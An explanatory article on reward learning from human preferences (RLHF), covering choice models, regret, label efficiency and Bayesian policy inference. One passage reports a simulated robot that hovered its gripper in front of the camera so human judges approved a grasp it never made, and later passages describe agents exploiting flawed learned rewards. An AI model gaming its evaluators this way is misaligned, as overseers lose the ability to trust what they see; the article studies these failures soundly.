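# Learning reward functions from human comparisons and ratings: how it works, what it costs and how many labels it takes

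## Background: teaching an agent by judging what it does

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, acts in an environment and learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Normally a designer writes the rule that assigns the reward. For some tasks nobody knows how to write that rule, so people judge samples of the agent's behaviour instead. A separate reward model learns from their judgements to predict reward, and the agent trains on the predictions. Older papers call this preference-based reinforcement learning, and the newer name is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) uses RLHF as the broader term because it also covers ratings, corrections and remarks in ordinary language.

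### A decision problem with the reward missing

Researchers usually model a task as a Markov decision process. At every time step the environment is in some state s and the agent takes an action a. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on s and a, and a reward function r(s, a) gives a number for the step. The rule by which the agent chooses its actions is its policy. A policy at work leaves behind a trajectory, the recorded sequence of states and actions, and a short piece of a trajectory is a segment. The return of a trajectory τ adds up its rewards:

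R(τ) = r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less, unless γ = 1, when all rewards count equally. The environment is partly random, and often the policy is too, so the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average return over all the trajectories the policy might produce.

Researchers often use Hopper, a simulated robot with one leg and three motorised joints, as a test bed. Its state consists of its height, the angles of its body parts and their speeds, and an action sets the force at each joint. If the task is a backflip, the simulator can calculate how the robot will move, but it has no number for how good the backflip is. In *Model-Free Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann (2016) write such a problem as MDP\R, a Markov decision process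 without its reward function, using notation from earlier work by Abbeel and Ng on learning from demonstrations. The states, actions, transition probabilities and discount factor remain, but a judge replaces the reward function r. The agent can send queries to the judge, and each answer is a label.

### Writing the reward, showing the behaviour, recognising it

In *Robotic modelling of the teacher's values and mistakes*, Sebag, Akrour and Schoenauer (2013) wrote that a learner can draw on a reward function, an expert who demonstrates the behaviour, or a teacher who knows enough to judge it. Someone training an agent to do a backflip might choose to judge its attempts, because they may recognise a good backflip without being able to demonstrate one or write a reward function for it.

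The researchers behind the backflip did try to write a reward. It took them two hours, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), and they arrived at this:

reward = backroll × (1 + 0.3 × height + 0.1 × vel_act + 0.05 × backslide)

Backroll is the speed at which the body rotates backwards, vel_act is force times speed, summed over the joints (roughly, how hard the motors work), and backslide is the speed of backward travel. A robot trained on this formula learns to flip, but less elegantly than one trained on human judgements, which took a person less than an hour to give. The formula has no term for landing upright, and a designer couldn't work out from knowing what a backflip is that height should have a weight of 0.3.

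Some tasks are harder to capture in a reward function than a backflip. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the backflip example, also mentions a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. Its designer would have to define "clean" or "scrambled" as a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a simple approximation may well reward behaviour that nobody wanted. In other fields, the problem is that the reward values are arbitrary. *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2012) cites a simulation of cancer treatment in which the designers set the reward for the patient's death at −60. A different value would strike a different balance between survival and the drug's side effects, and it is hard to see what could make −60 the right one.

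Learning from demonstrations avoids these numbers. The agent can copy what an expert does, or it can infer a reward function that would explain the expert's choices, which is called inverse reinforcement learning. But somebody has to perform the behaviour, and a person demonstrating a backflip to Hopper would have to control three joints at once in a body quite unlike a human one. Demonstration is even harder in swarm robotics, where many small robots act together, because people know what the swarm should achieve but usually not what each robot should do to achieve it. Kaufmann and colleagues add that agents trained on demonstrations struggle to outperform the demonstrator, and that people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would like a machine to adopt.

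Recognising a backflip is much easier, because the judge doesn't need to know which joint should push when. People can judge a task well without being able to do it well themselves. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment with Deep TAMER, a system that learns from a trainer's running feedback. The trainers also attempted the task, and the agent they had trained outperformed them.

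People cannot always recognise good behaviour. OpenAI reports that a simulated robot meant to grasp an object instead placed its gripper between the object and the camera. The human evaluators approved because it appeared to be grasping the object. The researchers addressed this problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth. An agent trained on human judgements learns to do what looks right to the judge, so the method depends on that being close enough to what is right.

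### Comparisons and ratings

A comparison is a judgement of which of two segments, trajectories or responses is better. In the backflip experiment, a person watched two short clips of Hopper and picked the one closer to a backflip, or marked them as equally good or impossible to compare. A rating is a score, or a class such as "bad" or "good", given to one segment or trajectory by itself.

Chess commentators have rated moves for decades, though not for machine learning. Fürnkranz and colleagues point to their annotation symbols, which range from "??" for a blunder through four intermediate grades to "!!" for an excellent move. The grades have a clear order, but no one can say how many extra wins separate one from the next. Commentators also use symbols to rate positions, such as "white is better", which measure something different. A move can be bad because it misses an immediate checkmate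 and still leave the player in a good position. Anyone who asks for ratings must therefore make clear what raters should grade.

A strict choice between two clips carries at most one bit of information, while a grade on a six-step scale can carry up to log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits. But a rating has no built-in point of reference, so the rater has to keep the scale steady over hundreds of clips. A clumsy backward hop may earn a "good" in the first ten minutes, when all the other clips show the robot falling over, and a "bad" an hour later. In a comparison, the other clip is the reference. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons mainly because they found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores.

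The two things in a comparison must be comparable. If one clip starts with the robot upright and the other with it lying on its back, the judge has to allow for the difference. Sometimes no ranking is right, as when one course of cancer treatment leaves a smaller tumour but another does less harm through the drug, and a doctor may reasonably decline to rank them. Numerical rewards can't represent this, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger. Fürnkranz and colleagues therefore assume only a partial order over trajectories, in which some pairs have no ranking. Most later work instead assumes that a single hidden reward function underlies the person's answers.

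### Why a few labels have to go a long way

In principle a person could sit beside the agent and supply the reward at every step, but neural networks trained by reinforcement learning on games or simulated robots need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. The backflip needed only about 70 hours of simulated time, yet a person watching at normal speed would have spent nearly two working weeks on it, assigning a number many times a second. Kaufmann and colleagues add that the agent would have to wait for each score, although simulators run far faster than real time, and that people are poor at giving consistent numbers for single actions.

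A person answered about 900 queries in less than an hour. Each query showed two clips of one to two seconds each, so the person saw between half an hour and an hour of footage, or roughly one per cent of the robot's 70 hours of experience. The reward model learned from these judgments and then assigned a reward to every step of the 70 hours. The labels therefore train the policy only indirectly, through the reward model, and whether a given number of them is enough depends on how well that model generalises. Its errors matter more than they would in an ordinary prediction task, because the agent searches for whatever behaviour the model scores highly, including bad behaviour that the model overrates.

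### From swarm robots to language models

Some earlier systems, such as TAMER (2009), the forerunner of Deep TAMER, learned from rewards that people gave during training. Two groups independently introduced learning from preferences in 2011. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag's *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (2011) was aimed at swarm robots. The robot demonstrates a policy, an expert ranks it against earlier ones, and the robot uses the rankings to estimate which new policy to try, with a limit of a few dozen to a couple of hundred rankings. The other group's work grew into the formal framework of Fürnkranz and colleagues, which derives preferences over policies from preferences over trajectories. Roughly, one policy beats another if, for any trajectory, it is at least as likely to produce that trajectory or a better one. In 2012, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag's *APRIL* added a way of choosing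 the next demonstration to make the expert's answer as useful as possible. The same year, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli's *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* replaced whole demonstrations with pairs of short snippets and kept a probability distribution over what the expert might want. Christiano and colleagues brought the idea to deep neural networks in 2017, and *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) applied it to text. There the policy is the language model, the state is the text so far, and an action is the choice of the next token (a word or part of one). People judge pieces of writing instead of video clips; for OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, they compared two summaries of the same post.

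### What counts as good enough

Studies of this method report how many labels they needed to reach acceptable performance, and they measure acceptable performance in three quite different ways.

Most studies of games and simulated robots take a benchmark that already has a reward function, hide this "true reward" from the learner, and use it to score the result. They usually compare the learner with an agent trained on the true reward from the start, and the aim is to come close to that agent's score. This comparison makes sense if the judge prefers whichever segment has the higher total reward. Scripted labels, which come from a program that reads the true reward, can meet this condition exactly, but people's judgments may not, and sometimes should not. For example, Christiano and colleagues trained an agent to drive level with the other cars in the racing game Enduro, which awards points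 for overtaking, so an agent that succeeded at this would score poorly in the game. This kind of evaluation is also limited to tasks that already have a reward function, where learning one from human judgments is unnecessary.

Where there is no true reward, people can watch the behaviour and judge whether it fulfils the goal. Christiano and colleagues assessed the backflip this way. They report that Hopper consistently flips, lands upright and repeats the flip, and they published videos for readers to check. This evidence is convincing for a backflip, but it provides no numerical score, so it is hard to say whether 900 labels did better than 600 would have done.

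Researchers often evaluate language models by their win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the trained model's response to a baseline's. A win rate of 50 per cent means parity. The baseline might be the same model before training on preferences, or text written by a person, and a high win rate is easy to achieve against a weak baseline.

A label count is hard to interpret without knowing the task, the source of the labels and the standard of success. Akrour and colleagues found in 2012 that APRIL needed about 15 rankings on each of two problems, while the backflip took 900 comparisons. The two counts don't measure relative efficiency, because the experiments differed in all three respects. APRIL's problems were driving a car up a hill and setting drug doses in the cancer simulation, and in both the policy had two inputs and one output. A program supplied the labels. For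 the car, it ranked higher whichever trajectory reached the top sooner or, failing that, came closer to it. To succeed, APRIL had to match an agent that had learned by inverse reinforcement learning from an expert's trajectory. The backflip involved a far more complicated body, the researchers themselves supplied the labels, and success was judged by eye.

The labels also covered different amounts of behavior. A single APRIL label covered a whole trajectory, up to 1,000 time steps for the car, while a backflip label covered a second or two of movement. Christiano and colleagues estimate that they collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's group had earlier, using less than ten times as much human time.

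An agent can also learn about a task without labels. In the usual version of Hopper, the episode ends when the robot falls over, which gives the agent some information about what the designers wanted. Christiano and colleagues removed such endings from their tasks so that the agent would have to learn from the judgements alone. If a study keeps them, its agent gets information that the label count doesn't include, so its method will appear to need fewer labels.

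## From a choice between two clips to a reward function

A label in the backflip experiment records which of two clips a person preferred, but the agent needs a reward for every time step. To infer rewards from these labels, researchers assume a choice model, a formula for the probability that a person prefers one option to another, given the value of each. They then look for the reward function that makes people's choices most probable.

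### The logistic choice model

Suppose a person values a clip at the sum of its rewards, and call the sums for two clips R₁ and R₂. A perfectly consistent judge would always pick the clip with the larger sum. Real people waver when two clips are close, so the model adds a random error to the difference R₁ − R₂, and the person picks clip 1 if the result is above zero. If the error follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with heavier tails than the normal one, and its scale is 1, the probability of picking clip 1 is

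P(1 over 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R₁ − R₂))) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the formula from these assumptions. Statisticians call it the Bradley-Terry model and have used it since 1952 to rank items from pairwise comparisons. Christiano and colleagues compare it to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference in points estimates the probability that one player beats the other. They sum the rewards in a clip without a discount factor, which amounts to assuming that the person doesn't care when in the clip something good happens.

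The psychologist Thurstone introduced an older alternative in 1927, which uses a normally distributed error. *Methods for Ordinal Peer Grading* (2014) describes a judge who draws a value for each item from a normal distribution centred on the item's true quality, with variance 1/2, and picks the item with the larger value. The difference between two such draws has variance 1, so the probability of picking clip 1 takes the probit form Φ(R₁ − R₂), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

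The two forms nearly agree when the sums are close. If both errors have the same standard deviation (about 1.81, that of the logistic error above), a difference of 1 gives a probability of 0.731 in the logistic form and 0.709 in the probit form. When the sums are far apart, the two forms give very different chances of a wrong pick. For a difference of 10, the chance is about 1 in 22,000 in the logistic form and about 1 in 57 million in the probit form. *Bayesian Paired-Comparison with the bpcs Package* (2021) gives two reasons for preferring the logistic form: the estimates are nearly identical in practice, and the formula is easier to compute. *Parameter Estimation for Thurstone Choice Models* (2017), however, shows that the choice of error distribution can significantly affect statistical inference.

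### Fitting rewards to answers

The loss for one label is −ln P, where P is the probability that the model gave to the person's actual answer. Added up over all labels, this is the cross-entropy loss:

loss = −Σ [μ₁ ln P(1 over 2) + μ₂ ln P(2 over 1)]

For a strict choice, μ is 1 for the clip the person picked and 0 for the other.

Say the reward model predicts rewards that sum to 3 for the first clip and 2 for the second. Then exp(3) is about 20.1 and exp(2) about 7.4, so the predicted probability that the person picks the first clip is 20.1 / 27.5, or 0.731. The loss is −ln 0.731 = 0.313 if the person picks the first clip and 1.313 if they pick the second. A useful benchmark is 0.693, the loss on every label for a model that always gives each clip a probability of one half.

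Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to lower the total loss. A label in favour of the first clip pushes R₁ up and R₂ down with a strength of 0.269, the probability the model had given to the other answer. A label in favour of the second clip pushes the opposite way with a strength of 0.731, so surprising answers move the rewards more than expected ones. Because R₁ is a plain sum, the push is equal for every time step in the clip. A single label doesn't show which moments led the person to choose the clip, so the reward model can only separate the good moments from the rest by fitting many clips that share some moments and not others. Christiano and colleagues fit an ensemble of such models and average their predictions.

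### Mistakes, ties and pairs without a ranking

The logistic formula implies that people almost never get an obvious comparison wrong. Yet a person can press the wrong key or look away during any comparison, however easy. Christiano and colleagues therefore assume a 10 per cent chance that the person answers at random, which changes the probability to

P′ = 0.9 P + 0.05

In the example, the extra term only lowers 0.731 to 0.708, but it has a large effect on blatant mistakes. If R₁ exceeds R₂ by 10 and the person picks the second clip, the loss without the term is about 10, as much as the total from 32 correct answers like the one in the example. With the term, P′ can't fall below 0.05, so the loss is about 3. The mistake also pushes on the rewards with less than a thousandth of its former strength, so it has almost no effect on the reward model. The 10 per cent is the researchers' assumption,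 and measured error rates vary with the task and the people.

A tie counts as half a vote for each clip, so μ₁ = μ₂ = 0.5. In the example (without the random-answer term), a tie would give a loss of 0.813, and training could lower it to 0.693 by making the two sums equal. Two ties on the same pair produce the same loss as two opposite answers, so the method treats a viewer who finds two backflips equally good much like two viewers who disagree about them.

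When a person marks two clips as impossible to compare, Christiano and colleagues leave the pair out of the data. The person has spent time on the question without producing a label, and the fitted reward function will still rank the pair.

### How much information one answer carries

A strict choice carries at most one bit, so n such labels can distinguish at most 2ⁿ reward functions. Even if all 900 backflip labels had been strict choices, they would have carried at most 900 bits, far too few to determine all of a neural network's adjustable parameters. Much of what the network predicts about new behaviour must therefore come from its design and its inputs. The labels narrow down the reward functions that the design and inputs allow.

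Most labels carry less than one bit of information. Suppose the two clips' reward sums differ by 1, and either clip seems equally likely to be better before the person answers. The person picks the better clip with probability 0.731, so the answer gives about 0.16 bits of information about which clip is better. If the sums differ by 10 and the person answers at random 10 per cent of the time, the answer gives about 0.71 bits. An answer that the reward model could already predict with confidence gives almost no information.

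The limit applies to each answer, however long the clips are. *SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026) points out that many comparisons of short clips therefore give more information than a few comparisons of long ones, even if the total footage is the same. Its analysis of a method that trains a policy directly from such comparisons finds that clips can be too short as well as too long.

### What comparisons leave undetermined

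Even unlimited comparisons between clips of equal length can't determine whether a constant has been added to every reward. Adding 5 to the reward of every time step raises the sums for two 50-step clips by 250 each, so their difference doesn't change, and neither do the predicted probabilities. Researchers therefore choose the constant by convention. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) requires all the scores to add up to zero, and Christiano and colleagues shift the predicted rewards so that they average zero.

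The convention is harmless if every episode lasts equally long, because the constant then adds the same amount to every trajectory. But if the agent's behaviour decides when the episode ends, the constant can make the wrong policy optimal. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a grid in which the agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. Adding 2 to every step turns the penalty into a bonus of 1, so the best policy is to avoid the goal forever. Both reward functions fit comparisons of equal-length segments equally well. Knox and colleagues suspect that this is one reason why Christiano and colleagues, among others, made all their episodes the same length.

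The comparisons also don't determine the scale of the reward when nobody knows how noisy the person's answers are. Doubling all the rewards and the spread of the error leaves every probability unchanged. Fixing the error's scale at 1 sets a scale for the reward, but the size of the learned rewards then depends partly on how consistent the judge was. Two judges with the same preferences can produce rewards of different sizes because one paid more attention. Doubling the rewards doesn't change which policy is best, so this is harmless unless training combines the learned reward with something else, such as a penalty, whose relative weight would then change.

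Some noise in the answers is useful. Knox and colleagues describe a choice between a safe action that earns 0 and a gamble with equal chances of winning a prize and losing 10 points. The gamble is worth taking if the prize is 11 points but not if it is 9. A judge who compares the outcomes and never makes mistakes ranks winning above safety and safety above losing in both cases. A judge who sometimes errs will err less often when the gap between outcomes is wider, so the frequency of errors contains information about the size of the prize. This works only to the extent that the assumed error distribution is correct.

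### Do people judge clips by their summed reward?

The choice model also assumes that people care only about the reward inside the clip. In the grid with the goal, suppose one two-step clip shows the agent walking towards the goal and another shows it walking away. Both have a summed reward of −2, so the model predicts that people are equally likely to choose either one, but most people would surely prefer the first.

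Knox and colleagues propose that people judge a segment by its regret, which is how much return the agent gave up by not acting as well as possible. Write V*(s) for the value of a state s, the highest expected return that an agent can still collect from there. If actions have predictable results, then

regret = V*(start) − (R + V*(end))

where R is the summed reward of the segment. The walk towards the goal has a regret of 0. The walk away has a regret of 4, because it costs two steps and leaves the agent two steps further off. Putting the regrets into the logistic formula in place of the sums, with the lower regret winning, gives a 98 per cent probability that a person prefers the first walk. Where chance affects the results, the regret of a step compares the action with the best available one before anyone knows the outcome. Buying a lottery ticket is then a mistake even if the ticket wins.

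To test this on people, the researchers recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk for a delivery game on a 10 × 10 grid. A van gained 50 points at its destination, lost 50 if it hit a sheep, and lost 1 or 2 per move depending on the road, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. Participants learned these rewards as sums of money and played the game before comparing 40 to 50 pairs of short segments. After the researchers removed people who had misunderstood the game or weren't paying attention, they had 1,812 labels from 50 people. On labels held back from fitting, the average loss was 0.62 for summed reward and 0.57 for regret, against 0.69 for guessing. This means the regret model assigned a probability of roughly 57 per cent to the answer a person chose, and the summed-reward model roughly 54 per cent. Regret fits better, but it still leaves a lot of human behaviour unexplained.

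The difference mattered more when there were few labels. The researchers split the human labels into smaller sets, fitted a reward to each, and counted a policy as near-optimal if it scored above 0.9 on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is the best possible one. With about 18 to 90 labels, the regret model produced near-optimal policies more often. With about 180 or more, both models always did. The researchers had collected a second batch of pairs solely to improve the summed-reward model's results, and without that batch that model did worse than a random policy.

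Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to change how people judged paths in the delivery game. They taught ten people to compute summed reward and ten to compute regret, and each group's answers moved significantly towards the model it had learned. In another experiment, people received the same training and then judged a different game, with a spaceship. The summed-reward training still had a significant effect there, but the regret training did not, possibly because it had tired people out. Even so, untrained people followed regret more closely than the trained people followed summed reward. Changing only the question had a smaller effect. Asking nine people "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved their answers slightly but significantly towards summed reward, while asking "Which path reflects better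 decision-making?" produced no significant shift towards regret.

The two studies' results agree, but the studies share several authors and use small grid worlds. Their participants had also learned the rewards and played the game beforehand, which may itself encourage people to think ahead. There is less evidence from other settings. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) had five volunteers compare animated segments with the summed reward displayed above each one. When the higher-scoring segment looked clumsy or indirect, most of them preferred the lower-scoring one. People can evidently overrule a score they are shown, but this type of pair was picked out as an illustration, so the result doesn't show how often they do.

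### What the standard method learns from people who look ahead

The summed-reward model has nevertheless been used successfully to train simulated robots, game-playing agents and language models. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation. A segment's regret is the sum, over its steps, of the negative of the optimal advantage A*(s, a), which measures how much worse an action is than the best one available. If people judge by regret and a researcher fits their answers with the summed-reward formula, the researcher learns A* rather than the reward.

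A* works well as a reward. It is 0 for the best action in every state and negative for all others, so the highest possible total is 0, and an agent reaches it only by acting optimally at every step. The best policies are therefore the same as under the true reward. Learning is also faster, because a mistake lowers the reward immediately instead of many steps later. An agent that had A* exactly would not need reinforcement learning, since it could take the highest-scoring action in each state.

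A function fitted to a limited number of labels only approximates A*, so its best actions may score a little above or below 0, and these small errors can add up. The agent's best plan is to circle forever if it can find a loop with a positive total. If every loop has a negative total, its best plan is to end the episode, even in a task where it ought to carry on. Knox and colleagues ran 1,080 simulations on small grids, comparing agents that treated the fitted function as a reward with agents that took the highest-scoring action. The two performed differently in 75 runs, and in 73 of those the sign of the best loop's total correctly predicted which would do better. As a partial remedy, the researchers added zero-reward steps to the end of finished episodes and included these in the comparisons, which brought the scores of the best actions closer to 0.

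### When the judge is wrong about the world

The regret model assumes that the judge knows the best course of action. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, describe a person who wants a robot to reach treasure on the right of a grid and wrongly believes that a robot leaving the grid on the left will re-enter on the right. This person prefers clips in which the robot heads left. A learner that correctly models the left edge as a wall and interprets the preference as a judgement of regret will infer that the left edge is rewarding in itself.

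One proposal is to score a clip by its bootstrapped return, R + V(end), where R is the reward collected during the clip and V is the person's own estimate of what will follow, which may be wrong. The learner fits the reward function r and V together, then keeps r and discards V. In a simulation on a 5 × 5 grid, two scripted judges had the same goal, but one was programmed to assume that the robot could pass through the outer walls. The learner recovered the same reward function from both. It needed about 15,000 comparisons of three-step trajectories to bring the typical error down to 0.1, on a scale where the rewards ran from 0 to 1. That is a lot for 25 squares, although recovering the reward itself is a stricter standard than finding a good policy. Comparing trajectories that ended on the same square needed fewer labels, because V then cancels out. Both judges were programmed to follow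 the bootstrapped model, so the simulation doesn't test whether people follow it.

If people do judge this way, the standard loss can produce a reward function that leads to very bad behaviour. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, analyse a task with three states: a waiting area worth 0, a stepping stone worth −1 per step, and a goal with a large reward, after which the agent goes back to a long wait. Someone who looks ahead will prefer clips that end on the stepping stone. A reward model that depends only on the state then learns a high reward for the stepping stone, and the agent stays there permanently, which gives the worst possible average reward. Marklund and colleagues see the same pattern in an earlier experiment with the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent climbed to the top of a ladder on the way to a key and stayed there.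 A reward that depends only on the state cannot distinguish staying from passing through. An exact advantage function would avoid this problem because it penalises staying put.

Other objections concern the agent's ability. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh, Knox and colleagues (2025) compare a short road along a cliff with a longer, safer one. A judge who assumes perfect driving should prefer the cliff road, but a mediocre agent trained on that preference may drive over the edge. They replace the optimal policy in the regret formula with the policy the judge believes the agent will follow. In their human study, simple interventions that changed people's beliefs about the agent's abilities significantly changed their preferences. Assmus and colleagues also object that a judge may not know the optimal policy, and assume instead that people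 extrapolate from the behaviour they are watching.

These models all agree when actions have predictable results and the two trajectories start in the same state and run until the episode ends, because ranking them by regret is then the same as ranking them by summed reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses whole trajectories for its scripted labels because summed reward predicts human judgements of shorter segments poorly. Most experiments with scripted labels compare short segments by summed reward, so their label counts may be too low when the labels come from people who consider what would happen after the clip ends.

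## The Bayesian model: a probability distribution over what the person wants

Training with the cross-entropy loss produces one reward function, even when many others would explain the same answers almost as well. With few labels this is a real weakness, because nothing in the result separates what the person has made clear from what the learner has guessed. A Bayesian method keeps all the candidates and gives each one a probability. It begins with a prior, the probabilities before anyone has answered a query, and every label updates them by Bayes' rule:

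new probability ∝ old probability × chance of this answer if the candidate is right

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the learner divides the products by their total to make them add up to 1. The updated probabilities are called the posterior. Wilson and colleagues built their 2012 method on this rule, but their candidates are policies rather than reward functions, so the learner estimates what the person wants the agent to do without working out a reward.

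### A hidden target policy

For each query, the judge watches two trajectories that start in the same state, so neither begins from a better position. Wilson and colleagues assume that the judge has a target policy in mind and prefers the trajectory that looks more like what this policy would have done from that state.

In the experiments, a policy is a list of numbers, θ. A few features φ(s) describe the state s, and the agent picks action a with probability proportional to exp(φ(s)·θₐ), where θₐ is the part of the list for that action. If all the numbers are 0, every action is equally likely, while large numbers make the choice almost certain. The prior gives each number a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2, which makes extreme policies unlikely at the start.

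To compare two trajectories ξ and ξ′, the learner adds up how far apart their states and actions are at each step:

f(ξ, ξ′) = Σ ( ‖s − s′‖ + ‖a − a′‖ )

The target policy may act at random, so it doesn't define a single trajectory to compare with. The learner therefore uses an average: d(ξ, θ) is the expected distance between ξ and a run of policy θ from the same start. If θ is the target, the judge picks trajectory 1 with probability

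P(1 over 2) = Φ((d(ξ₂, θ) − d(ξ₁, θ)) / σ)

This is the probit form again, with a difference of distances in place of the reward model's difference of reward sums. The noise level σ was 1 in the experiments.

A judge who follows this formula penalizes every departure from the target policy, even an improvement. If the target policy drives a car up a hill and a clip shows a quicker way up, the formula predicts that the judge will prefer a slower clip that matches the target. The distance also adds positions, angles and speeds without rescaling them, so a change of units would change the predicted answers. Wilson and colleagues note that a more sophisticated distance could replace it.

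### One update by hand

In the mountain car problem, a car in a valley has an engine too weak to drive straight up the steep slope on the right, so it has to reverse up the other side to gather speed. Suppose there are only three candidate policies: A reverses, B coasts, and C drives right at full power. The judge compares a clip of the car reversing with a clip of it driving right. A's behaviour is closer to the reversing clip by a distance of 1, C's is closer to the other clip by 1, and B's is equally far from both. The probability that the judge picks the reversing clip is Φ(1) = 0.841 if A is the target, Φ(0) = 0.5 if B is, and Φ(−1) = 0.159 if C is.

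The judge picks the reversing clip. Multiplying each prior of 1/3 by the chance of this answer gives 0.280, 0.167 and 0.053, which add up to 0.5, and dividing by 0.5 gives the posterior. A second pair of clips with the same three answer probabilities, and a second answer in favour of reversing, moves it further:

| Candidate | Prior | Chance of this answer | After one answer | After two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
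| A (reverses) | 0.333 | 0.841 | 0.561 | 0.720 |
| B (coasts) | 0.333 | 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.254 |
| C (drives right) | 0.333 | 0.159 | 0.106 | 0.026 |

If the second answer had gone the other way, B would have had the highest probability, at 0.483, and A and C would have had 0.258 each. Two contradictory answers favor B because under B each answer was equally likely to go either way. No candidate's probability ever reaches exactly zero, so later answers can make up for a mistaken one.

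### Sampling the posterior

The policies in these experiments had between 12 and 100 numbers, so the learner can't list the candidates in a table. It can calculate how probable one policy is relative to another, but no simple formula describes the whole posterior, so Wilson and colleagues draw a large sample of policies from it with Hybrid Monte Carlo. The algorithm treats the current policy as a ball on a landscape where more probable policies lie lower. It gives the ball a random push, follows its path for a while, and records where it ends up. After many pushes, the share of recorded policies in each region roughly matches that region's posterior probability.

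To follow the path, the learner needs the slope of the landscape, which depends on how each expected distance d would change if θ changed slightly. This also has no formula, so the learner estimates it by simulation. It runs the policy several times from the start state of a query, measures how far each run ends up from the two clips, and works out which changes to θ would have made the closer runs more likely. It does this for every label collected so far, and again whenever the ball moves. The method therefore saves the judge's time but requires a great deal of simulation. At the end, the learner keeps the most probable policy in its sample, and this is the policy scored in the experiments.

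### Choosing the next pair of clips

The posterior can also guide the choice of the next query. Wilson and colleagues proposed two rules for this, and both use a distribution of plausible start states that the designer supplies.

Query by disagreement draws a start state, draws two policies from the posterior, and estimates how far apart their trajectories would be. If the expected distance exceeds a threshold, the judge sees one trajectory from each policy. Otherwise the learner tries another start state, and if none passes after a set number of attempts, it uses the pair that disagreed most. With σ = 1, the threshold is about 1.64. At that distance, if both policies were deterministic and one was the target, the judge would pick the target's trajectory 95 per cent of the time. The rule avoids pairs that look alike, which people find hard to judge.

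Expected belief change generates many possible pairs in the same way and picks the one whose answer should change the posterior most. For each possible answer, the learner adds up the absolute changes in the candidates' probabilities, then averages the two totals, weighted by how likely each answer is. The reversing query above scores 0.455, because either answer would shift about 0.23 of probability between A and C. A pair of nearly identical clips would score close to 0. The learner can estimate these changes by reweighting policies it has already sampled, but the rule still took about ten times as much computation as query by disagreement.

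Later researchers often choose the query with the greatest expected information gain, a closely related idea.

### Four benchmarks

The researchers tested the method on four standard control problems. The paper gives two clip lengths for cart-pole and describes its averages as covering 20 runs in one place and 50 in another.

| Task | Goal | Numbers in the policy | Steps per clip |
|---|---|---|---|
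| Acrobot | Swing a two-link robot up into a handstand | 12 | 10 |
| Mountain car | Drive a weak car out of a valley | 16 | 10 |
| Cart-pole | Balance a pole on a moving cart | 12 | 10 or 20 |
| Bicycle | Keep a bicycle upright for 30,000 steps | 100 | 300 |

A program answered all the queries by comparing each clip with a near-optimal target policy that the researchers had designed by hand. Most scripted judges use the benchmark's reward to answer, but here the researchers used it only to score the learned policy. The learned policy matched the target policy's score on all four tasks with every method of choosing queries.

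The benefit of choosing queries carefully varied greatly by task. In mountain car, it took more than 500 random queries to match 50 chosen by expected belief change, and choosing queries this way also helped a lot in cart-pole. Many different policies in these two tasks produce almost the same behaviour, so random pairs tended to be hard to tell apart and to repeat earlier ones. The random rule also drew its policies from the prior throughout, so it kept showing behaviour that earlier answers had made improbable.

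In acrobot, 25 random queries were enough to identify the target, so query selection had little room to improve the result. It also helped little in the bicycle task. From most positions, a bicycle will fall whatever the rider does, and comparing two falls reveals little about which policy is better. Wilson and colleagues therefore started all the clips close to balance, where good riding is easy to recognise and turned out not to be rare among random policies. Using knowledge of the task to choose the starting positions reduced the need for query selection.

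These counts come from favourable conditions. The program generated its answers with the same formula that the learner used to interpret them, including the same distance and the same kind of noise. The experiments therefore show that the inference works when the model of the judge is correct, but not whether people judge this way. The policies also relied on hand-made features, which for mountain car were products and powers of position and speed, up to the cube of the position. And the method needs a simulator that, unlike a physical robot, can start from any chosen state, both to produce pairs with a common start and to estimate the slopes.

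### Weights on hand-made features

A target policy is specific to one body in one environment. If the car gets a stronger engine, the policy is out of date even though the goal hasn't changed. Most later Bayesian work has put the posterior over rewards instead. Katz, Le Bihan and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Learning an Urban Air Mobility Encounter Model from Expert Preferences*, add that a reward typically has fewer parameters than a policy and makes prior knowledge easier to include, but requires an extra step to turn it into a policy. Computing the probability of an answer also takes much less computation with a reward, because the learner scores the two trajectories the judge saw without running a simulation.

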